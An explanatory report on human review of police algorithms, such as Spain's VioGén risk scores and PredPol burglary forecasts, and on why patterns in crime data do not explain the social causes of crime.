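# Human review of algorithmic policing outputs and the limits of pattern detection in understanding social context

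## What police algorithms produce and who reviews it

Algorithmic policing is the use of software to help police decide where to patrol and whom to watch or protect, identify faces caught on camera, and find out what a large body of evidence contains. Some of the programs use machine learning, in which a computer works out its own rules from past data, though Ferris and Lyall (2025), in *New Technology, Old Injustice*, found that most police systems in Europe still rely on older statistical methods. The output is a forecast, a score, a match or a text, and forces generally present it as support for a human decision. In human review, someone inside the police checks the output before or after anyone acts on it. The reviewer often has to supply the social context that the software lacks: the economic conditions, relationships, institutions and shared meanings that explain why an act occurs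 or what it signifies.

### One score, from database to doorstep

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. It has run since July 2007, and Spain's Ministry of Equality describes it as a tool shared by national, regional and local police that predicts risk and follows cases over time. VioGén-2 replaced the first version in October 2024, and Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) announced a new operating protocol from 1 July 2025.

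According to El Cronista, when a woman reports an assault at a police station, officers immediately enter the case in the system, and those handling the complaint fill in forms about the risk she faces. The software uses the answers to assign a risk level, which shapes what the police do next. An officer may check on her by telephone if the level is low, while police may watch her home or assign patrols to protect her if it is extreme.

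A person could stop or correct this output at several points, starting before the software produces it. The officer who takes the statement decides what to write down, and Ferris and Lyall point out that the software worked from officers' reports of what women told them, not from the women's own testimony. If a woman mentions that the man has just lost his job and now waits outside the school, and the officer leaves that out, no later reviewer will find it in the file. The officer then sees the risk level and can accept it or choose a different one. A supervisor who assigns patrols can ask why a frightening account was rated low risk. The officer who telephones a week later can ask for a new assessment if what they hear no longer fits the level. The woman can object too, but only if somebody has told her what the level is and what it means for her.

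Ferris and Lyall report that officers follow the VioGén score in 95% of cases. This could be because officers accept the score without reading it, or because they review it carefully and it is usually right. Ferris and Lyall also wrote for Statewatch, a civil liberties group that wants a ban on such systems, and their material dates from 2023 and 2024, before the new protocol.

### Four kinds of output

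A place forecast predicts where and when crime is more likely. Berlin's police have a system for forecasting household burglary, called KrimPro. Officers or commanders usually see a forecast as a map with the riskier areas in a stronger colour. Most European systems extrapolate from past recorded crimes. Risk Terrain Modelling, which police in Paris use, instead starts from features of the place such as bars, stations and street lighting. Either way, the immediate result is a patrol, which may lead to identity checks, searches and arrests. Labelling a place can also change what officers are allowed to do there. In areas that Berlin's police designate as "places affected by crime", partly on statistical grounds, the law lets officers check identities without concrete suspicion of the person they stop.

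A risk score is a number or category for how likely a person is to offend or be harmed. VioGén scores potential victims. West Yorkshire Police use a tool called Corvus IOM Case to score how likely a person is to reoffend, according to Statewatch's article *England and Wales* (August 2026). Police responses to scores vary far more than their responses to maps. VioGén ties police measures to risk levels. In Los Angeles, Operation LASER gave people points for things like an arrest with a handgun, then sent officers pictures and details of those with the highest totals. Officers decided for themselves what to do when they met someone on the list, and their responses varied widely, as the sociologist Sarah Brayne told the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024). A reviewer who checks only how such a score was calculated therefore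 misses how officers decide to act on it.

Face matching compares a face in an image with stored photographs and returns the most similar ones. A match shows resemblance, and an officer still has to decide whether it is the same person. French police can search about 10 million facial photographs in a criminal records database called TAJ, and they run more than 1,600 searches a day on average, according to Ferris and Lyall. Investigators use these searches to look for suspects, and officers increasingly use them for identity checks. Police in England and Wales run live facial recognition from vans, comparing passers-by with a watchlist. A match can lead to a stop within moments, which leaves the reviewer very little time.

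The newest kind of output is text that generative AI produces from a prompt, such as a summary, translation, transcript or draft. PoliceAI, the national centre for police AI in England and Wales, plans pilots in up to 10 forces during 2026–27 to help officers sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence. Someone outside the police may act on such a text much later, for example a prosecutor deciding whether to charge. Evdoxia Taka, a researcher at the University of Glasgow, warned Statewatch that the software could add content to a witness statement and make a weak case look strong. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the campaign group Liberty, describes an error of this general type. It recounts how West Midlands Police relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot, which officers had not properly checked, when Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans were barred from a match in Birmingham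 in 2025.

### Who can see the output, and who can change it

"A human in the loop" can mean at least five different people. Four of them work inside the police and carry out human review. The fifth provides independent oversight, that is, scrutiny by a body outside the police chain of command. The arrangement differs from force to force, but the usual division looks like this:

| Reviewer | Usually sees | Can change |
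|---|---|---|
| Officer who acts | The output, and the person or street in front of them | What happens in this one case |
| Supervisor | Outputs and decisions across a team | Patrol plans and officers' decisions |
| Analyst | The records that went in, the settings, past outputs | Faulty records, the threshold for a flag, whether an output goes out |
| Auditor inside the police | Logs of many outputs and what followed | Nothing in a live case; can press chiefs to repair or withdraw the tool |
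| Outside body | Whatever the law or the force lets it see, and complaints from the public | Depends on its powers, from publishing criticism to ordering a halt |

The officer knows the most about the situation but the least about the software, and a system's design can make this worse. France's Gendarmerie had two forecasting tools, PredVol and PAVED, both now discontinued. Patrol officers could open PredVol's car-theft forecasts on a tablet, but only commanders could see PAVED, which also displayed the social and demographic variables that weighed most in its predictions. An officer sent to a street because of a PAVED prediction could not tell if it relied on, say, household income.

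Auditors and outside bodies seldom see a case while it is live, but they can examine thousands of cases together. Los Angeles ended Operation LASER after its police inspector general found no strong evidence that the programme reduced crime, and Chicago dropped its list of people at risk of gun violence after a similar investigation. An individual officer could not have discovered either failure from the pictures on a briefing sheet.

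A reviewer can also exist only on paper. Avon and Somerset Police said they had an ethics group to review their AI systems, but Cardoso cites a 2023 records request showing that the group had never met because no ethical issue had arisen with any model. Someone had evidently made that judgment without the group. Researchers at Northumbria University, who interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers and vendors between May 2025 and January 2026, concluded that the human in the loop often exists in name only and gives false assurance. European law prohibits police from basing certain decisions solely on automated processing, so a force has a reason to name a reviewer whether or not that person can do much.

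### The vocabulary of review

A *proxy* is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, as arrests are for offending. VeriPol, which Spain's National Police used to try to detect false robbery reports, learned from old reports that an officer had sorted into true and false. Investigators had not resolved all of those cases, so for some the officer's opinion served as a proxy for the truth. The police had stopped using VeriPol by March 2025 because, the Interior Ministry said, it lacked validity in court proceedings.

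The *reporting rate*, the share of crimes that reach police records, varies by group as well as by type of crime. Ferris and Lyall note that migrant women, poorer women and women with children often do not report violence against them. VioGén can score only reported cases.

An invented example illustrates two further terms. A police force scores 10,000 people, of whom 100 will commit a serious assault in the coming year. The *base rate*, meaning how common the predicted event is in the whole group, is 1%. The software flags 400 people, and 40 of them go on to commit a serious assault. *Precision*, meaning the share of flagged people or places for which the prediction proves right, is therefore 10%. The rate of serious assault is ten times as high in the flagged group as in the whole group, but 360 of the 400 flagged people will not commit one, and the software has missed 60 of the 100 who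 will. A vendor and a critic could each quote an accurate figure from this example and give an officer opposite impressions of the software.

Precision can be far higher when the task is to match records. In 2023, German police took more than 10,000 actions based on hits in airline passenger data, and 8,284 of the hits, roughly four in five, were correct. The police still acted against well over a thousand people because of a wrong match.

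A *feedback loop* occurs when police act on an output and the resulting records shape later outputs. For instance, extra patrols in a neighbourhood find more drug possession, which the next forecast counts as an increase in crime.

The remaining terms concern the reviewer. *Automation bias* is following an output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The Northumbria researchers warn that accuracy can make this bias worse, because people may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right and miss its rare errors. They also warn that errors can compound when one tool feeds another. *Confirmation bias* is seeking or accepting evidence because it fits what one already believes, and it can occur without software. An officer who expects burglars to be young men in hoods will find it very easy to act on a burglary forecast. The two biases can also conflict, since an officer with a strong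 hunch may reject a sound score that contradicts it. An *override* is a decision to depart from the output, and it can correct a mistake or introduce one. To tell which, a force has to record the outcomes of its overrides as well as their number.

### What police were using in 2025 and 2026

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Kotsoglou, McClory-Tiarks and Oswald, 2025) is an interim account of the project that gives the broadest public picture of these tools in England and Wales. The project's map, which followed in June 2026, lists 70 AI tools across the whole criminal justice system, including prosecution, prisons and probation. Northumbria University counts 27 as live and around 34 as trials or pilots, while Statewatch, using the same map, counts 27 trials and more than a dozen "experiments" or unclear uses. About 40% of the tools use generative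 AI for at least one task. The list does not show how many forces use each tool, but an earlier Amnesty International UK survey, cited by Ferris and Lyall, found that 32 of 46 UK forces used place forecasts and 11 used tools that score or profile individuals.

The Home Office is spending £4 million on an interactive map to detect and predict crime across England and Wales by 2030, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. PoliceAI, a centre that ministers announced in January 2026, opened on 10 June with £75 million over three years. In its launch notice, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government promised independent tests of accuracy and bias and a first version of a public register of tools by the autumn. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), PoliceAI will supply evidence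 about tools, but it will not judge whether using one is ethical or take operational decisions on outputs. The chief officer of each force remains responsible for both. Disclosure in the register should follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so some tools or details may never appear.

In continental Europe, use varies and the evidence is thinner, because police and ministries refused or ignored many of the researchers' requests. Three German states were using systems that forecast crime from past records, down from six in 2018, and three held licences for data-mining software from the American company Palantir. Spain's National Police used a patrol-planning system nationwide, and a commercial product, EuroCop, had reached seven regions. In France, hundreds of municipal forces had a reporting application with a predictive module, although the Gendarmerie had dropped its own tools.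 Belgium had Risk Terrain Modelling in one police zone and a mapping product whose vendor claimed nearly 100 zones as users, a sales figure that deserves some suspicion.

American police departments adopted forecasting early, and several have abandoned it. The R Street Institute, a think tank broadly sympathetic to forecasting, cites Los Angeles, which dropped the place-forecasting product PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, which banned predictive policing the same year. In 2024, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, agreed to permanently end a programme that had sent deputies on repeated visits to people an algorithm had flagged. But SoundThinking, a police technology company, took over the clients of PredPol's successor, Geolitica, and now sells prediction as part of a wider set of products. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, told the National Academies workshop that forecasts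 may soon come "baked in" to the case management software officers use every day, whether or not their department sought them. New York's police department has kept its own narrower tool, Patternizr, which helps analysts link burglaries, robberies and thefts that victims have already reported and does not forecast who will offend.

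## Why patterns in crime data do not explain crime

Forecasting software finds patterns in police records. It may find that burglaries tend to follow other burglaries nearby, or that people with several recent arrests are more likely to be arrested again. Such patterns can be real and useful without explaining why the burglaries or arrests happen. The cause matters to a reviewer because police have to choose a response, and some responses work only against certain causes.

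### What criminologists think drives crime

Much of the research on crime and place began in Chicago, where the sociologists Clifford Shaw and Henry McKay mapped the home addresses of boys brought before the juvenile court in the first half of the twentieth century. Rates of court appearances were highest in poor districts near the city centre, and they stayed high for decades even as one immigrant group replaced another. Shaw and McKay therefore looked for the cause in the districts rather than in the character of any group. They argued that poverty, constant turnover of residents and weak links between ethnic groups undermined the families, schools, churches and clubs that would otherwise keep young people out of trouble. Criminologists call this social disorganisation. The court records Shaw and McKay used were only a proxy for offending, since they depended partly on which boys the police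 decided to bring in, and police software is affected by the same weakness.

Robert Merton, another American sociologist, proposed a different mechanism in 1938. He argued that Americans of every class learn to want material success, but many have no realistic legal way to achieve it, and this gap puts them under strain. Most people conform anyway. Some give up on success, and others pursue it by illegal means, which Merton called innovation. In this theory, poverty leads to theft mainly where poor people have the same ambitions as everyone else but lack the same opportunities. A database of incomes would therefore contain only part of the explanation. The theory does not explain well why most poor people never steal, or why teenagers commit vandalism that earns them nothing.

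Merton's argument is one reason researchers study inequality as well as poverty. Countries with wide income gaps tend to have more homicide, but criminologists disagree about how much of this is due to inequality itself and how much to the poverty that often accompanies it.

In 1997, Robert Sampson, Stephen Raudenbush and Felton Earls published a test of collective efficacy, which means trust among neighbours combined with a willingness to step in for the common good. They grouped Chicago's census tracts into 343 neighbourhoods of about 8,000 people each, and in 1995 interviewers questioned 8,782 residents in their homes. Residents said how likely their neighbours were to step in if, for example, children were skipping school on a street corner or a fight broke out in front of the house, and how far they agreed with statements about whether local people trusted and helped each other. Neighbourhoods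 that scored high on one set of questions usually scored high on the other (correlation 0.80), so the researchers combined the two into one measure.

Three census measures explained about 70% of the differences in collective efficacy between neighbourhoods: concentrated disadvantage (mainly poverty, unemployment and single-parent families), the share of immigrants, and how long residents stayed. After allowing for these, the researchers still found less violence where collective efficacy was higher, whether they measured violence by residents' descriptions, residents' own experience as victims, or homicides in police records. A neighbourhood two standard deviations higher in collective efficacy had an expected homicide rate about 40% lower.

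Adding collective efficacy to the analysis also reduced the statistical association between disadvantage and homicide by about a third. Weak collective efficacy may therefore be one way poverty leads to violence, but on these figures something else must account for most of the association. The study did not prove that weak collective efficacy causes violence, because living with violence may make people afraid to intervene, which would produce the same correlation. The researchers took account of homicide rates from 1988 to 1990 to reduce this problem, and the correlation remained, but they acknowledged that a survey taken at one time in one city could not settle the question. Maxwell, Garner and Skogan (2018), in *Collective Efficacy and Violence in Chicago Neighborhoods*, later reran the analysis from archived data and confirmed virtually all the main results. This makes a calculation error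 unlikely, but it does not show whether the findings would hold in other cities, such as Leeds or Marseille.

In Chicago, collective efficacy, which police data leave out, also predicted violent crime far better than the number of friends and relatives people had nearby, their membership of local organisations, or the services available to them. Neighbours may all know each other and still be unwilling to confront each other's children. In a separate analysis of the 125 neighbourhoods where more than three-quarters of residents were Black, poverty again went with low collective efficacy, and low collective efficacy with violence. This suggests that the cause was concentrated disadvantage rather than race. Software that detects only that crime is higher in Black neighbourhoods cannot distinguish between the two.

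### Can a model capture these causes?

Critics of predictive policing often say that a model cannot capture social causes. They may be making any of four arguments, some stronger than others.

One argument is that police do not record the causes of crime. A crime database holds offences, times and addresses, but not whether neighbours trust each other. Measuring such things takes a lot of work. For Sampson and Raudenbush's *Systematic Social Observation of Public Spaces*, researchers videotaped and rated more than 23,000 street segments in Chicago, then combined the results with census data, police records and a survey of more than 3,500 residents. But the obstacle is the expense of collecting the data rather than a limit on what models can do. In the 1995 survey, 20 respondents were enough to measure a neighbourhood's collective efficacy fairly reliably. Covering the whole city at that rate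 would take about 6,900 interviews, which is expensive but possible, and a force could then add the answers to its model.

Another argument is that the software represents the causes of crime only through a proxy, such as a postcode. A postcode reflects poverty, housing, trust among neighbours and years of police activity. This can help with prediction, because one variable stands in for several, but it makes explanation harder, because nobody can tell from the postcode which of them matters. Proxies also produce errors in particular places. A model that used census data to estimate collective efficacy would be fairly accurate across Chicago as a whole, but would underestimate it in poor neighbourhoods where residents do look out for each other's children.

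Data that act as proxies for race can also introduce discrimination. Law professor Rashida Richardson told the National Academies workshop that, because of racial segregation in the United States, most data about places also carry information about race. Segregation concentrated social problems in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods. Police then spent more time there, and their stops and arrests became crime data. A forecast from those data may look neutral because the software never used race. Uneven reporting of crime distorts the data further.

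The most widely applicable argument is that patterns in crime records do not establish what causes crime. A model trained on past records estimates how much crime to expect in a place from what happened in similar places. A commander wants to know how much crime there would be if she did something different, and the model's estimate can be a poor guide to that. Suppose police send most patrols to the streets with the most robberies. The records will show that robbery and patrols go together, and a model could correctly use heavy patrols to predict robbery. That does not mean withdrawing the patrols would stop the robberies. Adding more records of the same kind does not solve this problem, because they contain few cases in which police treated similar streets differently. A trial that deliberately varies policing across similar streets can help, as can a natural experiment, such as comparing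 similar districts after budget cuts close youth clubs in only some of them.

Sociologists face this difficulty as much as software companies do. The Chicago study found that trust and violence were associated, but a council could not assume from it that paying for street parties to build trust would reduce the homicide rate.

Crime patterns can change after a model is trained, such as when a factory closes, a landlord empties a block of flats, or a new drug arrives. Engineers can correct for this by retraining the model on newer records, but only after enough crimes have occurred under the new conditions. A youth worker or a shopkeeper may have noticed the change weeks earlier.

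### How well rich data predict individual lives

If missing information were the main obstacle, a much fuller record should make people much easier to predict. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this with the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, visited homes and tested the children's development. By the time the children were nine, the researchers had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, far more than any police force has.

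The organisers asked for predictions of six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (a measure of perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether it faced eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. Teams built their models using the outcomes for half the families. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen. In all, 160 teams made valid entries, and many used machine learning.

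The scoring compared each team's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the average, and 1 meant a perfect prediction. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A basic model with four pieces of information (the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it) did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and some families were hard for every team to predict.

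These scores are hard to compare across outcomes because the yes-or-no outcomes had very different base rates. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper about measuring predictive accuracy, notes that 6% of families in the training data faced eviction, compared with 21% for job loss and 23% for job training. A model could therefore be right about eviction 94% of the time by predicting that nobody would face it.

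None of the six outcomes was a crime, so the Challenge does not show how accurate a police force's own risk score is. But the teams had an easier job than the police in one respect, because they could learn from other children in the same study who had already reached 15, whereas a force has to use past cases to predict events that have not happened yet. Salganik and colleagues advised officials in criminal justice to check whether the accuracy they can achieve is good enough for the decision, and whether a complicated model beats a simple one or an expert by enough to justify its cost.

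Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a settled early childhood, but her father died after the last data used in the models were collected. Her mother became depressed, and Bella later dropped out of school. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale of 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. That term, he took his online classes in the basement, where he played video games.

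Other errors came from facts that existed before the prediction was made but were not recorded in a usable form. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. No survey question covered that neighbour. Hennessey answered in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In an interview, she described fights and being thrown out of the house, but the model could not use those details to distinguish her from other children who gave the same survey answer.

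The researchers divide prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error comes from differences between people whose records are identical, like Hennessey and the others who ticked that box, and no algorithm can remove it without new information. Learning error comes from poor estimates of the average outcome for people with the same record. Collecting more facts about each person reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error. Even if all 12,942 facts were yes-or-no answers, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived, so a model has very few similar cases to learn from.

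Better methods may improve predictions without explaining the outcomes they predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 and reports accuracy close to or better than that of genetic data or expert assessment. The study cautions that successful prediction does not reveal what connects the essays with how people's lives turned out. Similarly, a police force could one day have a far more accurate risk score and still not know how to help the person scored.

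### The case for prediction without causes

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer argued in 2015 that many decisions require only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, but someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. It is therefore reasonable to criticise a forecast for not explaining the weather only in the second case.

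Bail is a well-known example of prediction in criminal justice, because a judge has to estimate whether a defendant will return to court or commit a crime if released. According to Lundberg and colleagues, a paper by Kleinberg and others estimated that using a machine learning model in place of judges could reduce the number of people detained before trial by 40%, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. Although this is an estimate and not the result of an experiment, it is a serious reason not to dismiss prediction. It also assumes that the court can only release or detain people. If the court could also send reminders or pay bus fares, it would help to know whether people miss hearings because they forget, cannot get there or are running away.

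The decision to send a police patrol somewhere depends on both a prediction and a causal assumption. The commander needs to know where crime is likely, and she also expects the patrol to change what happens there.

Prediction has perhaps its strongest case in burglary. Homes near a recently burgled house face a higher risk for a short time, which criminologists call the near-repeat pattern. The same burglar may come back to streets he now knows, or the houses may share a weakness, such as an unlit alley behind them, that attracts different burglars. A patrol over the next few nights could help in either case. Lundberg and colleagues give a more general reason to expect success here. They think prediction may work better over very short periods, or when the past value of something is a good guide to its next value.

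*Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021) describes how a Swiss police station used burglary forecasts in 2016. An officer loaded the weekend's burglaries into a program called PRECOBS, which marked areas where it estimated a higher risk of another burglary within 72 hours. He then checked each alert and rejected one because the burglary behind it appeared to come from relationship trouble, so he did not expect a professional to return to the area. He confirmed the other alerts and sent them on for patrol planning. The forecasts relied on the assumption that a professional had committed each burglary and might return, and the officer could tell from the case file when that assumption was probably wrong.

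Methods that work for burglary may not work for violence, which often starts with an argument between people who know each other. In *Policing Predictive Policing*, Ferguson (2017) objected that police had applied methods with a solid research base in property crime to violent crime without equivalent studies.

Later results from Chicago weaken this objection as far as accuracy goes. In 2022, Victor Rotaru, Ishanu Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported that they could forecast violent and property crime about a week ahead. They divided the city into tiles roughly 1,000 feet across and used public records of past crimes and arrests, with no demographic data. They trained the model on data from 2014 to 2016 and tested it on the first months of 2017. It had an AUC of 0.87 for both kinds of crime, meaning that, given one day with a crime and one without, it would rate the day with the crime as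 riskier about 87% of the time. It performed similarly in other years when retrained on the three years before each, which suggests that changing conditions need not ruin a forecast for a whole city. The influence of past violence lasted for weeks, while that of property crime faded within days.

A high AUC does not mean that most warnings are right. Even at the most favourable setting in Chicago, 43% of property crime warnings and 46% of violent crime warnings were right. At a setting that caught 80% of property crimes, the model also flagged about a third of the days without one. The researchers also tested their method on data from a 2017 forecasting competition in Portland and beat the best entry in 119 of 120 categories. However, they already had the results when they ran their test, while the original entrants had to forecast months that had not happened yet.

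The researchers then used the model to simulate a rise in crime. Arrests increased in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones, which they interpreted as a sign that police favour wealthy areas when resources are short. They may be right, but the model connects two places whenever events in one help to predict events in the other, and this does not establish that one causes the other. In the University of Chicago's announcement of the study, Chattopadhyay acknowledged that "there are limitations" but suggested using the model to see what happens if enforcement increases in one area. Before relying on the answer, a police force would need to compare some of the simulated effects with what happened after real changes in enforcement.

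Risk Terrain Modelling comes closer to explanation because it starts from features of a place that someone might be able to change. Nancy La Vigne described an example from Newark, New Jersey, to the National Academies workshop, in which the method's maps showed gun violence clustering around bodegas, which are small neighbourhood shops. Residents discussed why this might be and interviewed owners and customers. The project eventually installed lighting in the neighbourhood, and certain violent crimes decreased, including in some areas with bodegas. Crime might have fallen anyway, so this is weak evidence that the lights worked. It is still a good example of how to use a forecast, because the map showed residents where to look and they went to find out what was happening there. A commander with the same map could instead have ordered more searches of people outside the shops.

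### One burglary cluster, three causes

In a hypothetical example, software flags a few streets after 14 burglaries in two months, most of them on weekday afternoons. The thieves mainly took power tools, bicycles and games consoles. The software correctly forecasts that more burglaries are likely the following week. At least three explanations would fit this pattern.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Response that fits |
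|---|---|---|
| The council has closed a youth club, and a few teenagers have started breaking into houses after school | The burglaries began soon after the closure; former club staff have noticed the same teenagers with new things | Reopen the club or offer something else at those hours |
| An experienced burglar has moved into the area | The method of entry is the same each time; forensic evidence links several houses | Investigate and arrest him |
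| A local trader has begun paying cash for used goods without asking where they came from | Different thieves seem to be involved; thefts from vans are rising too; stolen tools turn up in the shop | Inspect the trader and enforce the rules on second-hand sales |

The wrong response could waste much effort. If the trader is the cause, police may arrest two thieves and find that others take their place, because the shop still buys stolen goods. If one experienced burglar is responsible, reopening the club may help local teenagers, but the burglaries will continue. If the closed club is the cause, arresting the teenagers may stop these burglaries while giving several children a criminal record, and younger children will still have nowhere to go. The causes can also combine. An adult burglar might recruit bored teenagers and sell what they steal to the trader.

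These causes are all recent, so a model trained on last year's records could not have learned about them. Adding a column for youth clubs would not be enough. Councils may close clubs in places that are also losing jobs, so closures could correlate strongly with burglary even if reopening a club did nothing to reduce it. To be confident in reopening a club, the council would want to know what had happened to burglary in similar places that kept or reopened theirs.

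A burglary forecast is enough to decide where to send a patrol this afternoon. A visible officer may deter a teenager, a professional or someone hoping to sell a stolen drill, and the force cannot wait a month to find out which of them is responsible. If the officer only walks the streets, little is lost if the forecast is wrong. That changes if the officer starts stopping every teenager with a rucksack. Those stops make sense only if teenagers are committing the burglaries, and the forecast contains no evidence for that explanation over the other two.

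A forecast is also enough when the force has good evidence that a measure works whatever the cause. Free window locks might qualify if trials had shown that they prevented burglaries by both amateurs and professionals. But the force needs to look for a cause before it commits to months of extra patrols, or when the same streets keep reappearing on the map after each round of patrols. Someone then has to read the case files, talk to the club's former staff and visit the second-hand shop.

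The reviewer may not have the power to solve the problem. Charlotte Gill, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the National Academies workshop that police have neither the capacity nor the knowledge to address every underlying cause of crime. In this example, the police can arrest the burglar, but they may need the licensing authority's help with the trader, and only the council can reopen its club.

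## How to question a forecast of where crime will happen

Before sending anyone to the red squares on a forecast map, a sergeant or an analyst can ask seven questions:

1. Which crime does the forecast cover, in what area and over what period?
2. Whose reports produced the data?
3. How often have past forecasts been right?
4. Did they do better than a simple map of last year's incidents?
5. What do people who know the area think explains the cluster?
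6. What will officers do when they get there?
7. What record will their visit create?

A sergeant can ask about local knowledge and patrol plans at the start of any shift. Checking reporting rates and past accuracy takes an analyst longer, but she can do it once and print the results beside the map.

### Which crime, where and when

Most place forecasts are rankings. PredPol, the American product that researchers have studied most, divided a city into squares about 500 feet across and estimated a crime rate for each one. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula:

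$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_i)}$$

Here μ is the square's background rate, which comes from the past year's records. Each earlier crime in the square, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises the rate. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. The formula uses no information about the people who live there.

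Suppose, with invented numbers, that a square has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day and yesterday's burglary adds 0.03. The forecast for today is 0.05, or about one burglary for every 20 squares like it, yet this could still be the riskiest square in the district. The software marks its top 20 squares even on a quiet day, so a red square only means the estimated risk is higher there than elsewhere, and the sergeant needs the number to know how high the risk is.

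The label on the map may not help much either. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an American jurisdiction of over a million people where officers received a PredPol map for "All Crimes". The map covered only car break-ins, vehicle theft, robbery, assault and shots fired. On 20 November 2019 the department added burglaries of homes and businesses but kept the label. An officer could therefore have patrolled a square on the map looking for car thieves when the forecast came mainly from break-ins at the back of shops.

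### Whose reports made the data

According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. Officers then decide whether to record what the public reports. The paper cites research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. Racially mixed communities there were less willing to report crimes.

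In an invented example, two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 100 thefts in a year. Victims report 60% of thefts in Northside and 30% in Southside, so the software receives 60 reports from Northside and 30 from Southside. It forecasts twice as much theft in Northside, and a commander who divides patrols in proportion to the forecast sends two-thirds of them there. An analyst who knows the reporting rates can correct the totals by dividing each district's reports by its rate: 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, and 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100.

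Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied this problem using data from Bogotá. The city's chamber of commerce had asked about 10,000 people in 19 districts about crime in the first half of 2014. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police. The researchers simulated six years of crimes to match these rates, removed the unreported ones, and trained a model much like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose 50 hot spots from a grid of one-kilometre squares.

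When the researchers trained the model on all the crimes, it marked about the right number of hot spots in every district. When they trained it only on reported crimes, it marked about a fifth of the correct number in Usaquén, which had the highest share of victims and the lowest reporting rate. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it marked 26% too many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would mark it. The simulation included no patrols, so a feedback loop could not have caused these errors. A simple moving average of past crimes made similar errors, which suggests that they came from the data rather than the algorithm.

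The researchers then tried dividing each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots but often put them in the wrong squares. Suppose Southside's 100 thefts are spread over 50 streets, two on each, and the reporting rate is 30%. On about half the streets, neither victim will report the theft, and zero divided by 0.3 is still zero. On a few streets, both victims will report, and the correction will turn two thefts into nearly seven. A commander could use the corrected figures to divide officers between Northside and Southside, but not to choose which streets to send them to.

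The reporting rates may also be wrong. If the Bogotá survey covered each district equally, it reached about 525 people in each, perhaps 60 of them victims. In a sample that small, a true reporting rate of 20% could easily come out as 15% or 25%. Surveys also usually group victims by where they live, although many thefts happen elsewhere.

Evidence is mixed on whether people in poor areas report less crime, so a reviewer who has no local survey cannot safely assume that they do. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research that linked neighbourhood disadvantage to lower reporting of simple assault, but not of robbery or aggravated assault. In another study they cite, victims were more likely to report an assault when both they and the attacker were Black than with any other racial pairing. According to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), reporting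 depends markedly on whether residents see the police as just and legitimate, and less on how effective they think the police are. An analyst might therefore learn more from complaints against the police, or from a victim support charity that sees many people who never called the police, than from a map of incomes.

An analyst can also look for areas with unusual records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime patterns. The paper acknowledges that a difference does not establish that crimes are missing or what caused it, but it would show the analyst where to start asking residents.

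### How often past forecasts were right

Vendors sometimes quote a "hit rate", which can mean either precision or the share of all crimes that happened inside marked squares. A reviewer should ask for both, because marking more of the city captures more crimes but usually lowers precision.

Outsiders have rarely been able to check either figure. The Markup (2021), an American news outlet, noted that there were few independent reviews because the companies had not released their raw data. Two years later, its reporters examined 23,631 PredPol forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5 per cent, matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. A police captain told the reporters that officers had hardly used the forecasts, so patrols are unlikely to have prevented many of the crimes that were predicted but not reported.

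The Plainfield result means that an officer who went to a marked square expecting a crime would almost always have been wrong. It does not show whether the software was better than chance. Serious crime is rare in any one small square during one shift, so a forecast can be much better than chance and still usually be wrong, as in the earlier example of 400 flagged people.

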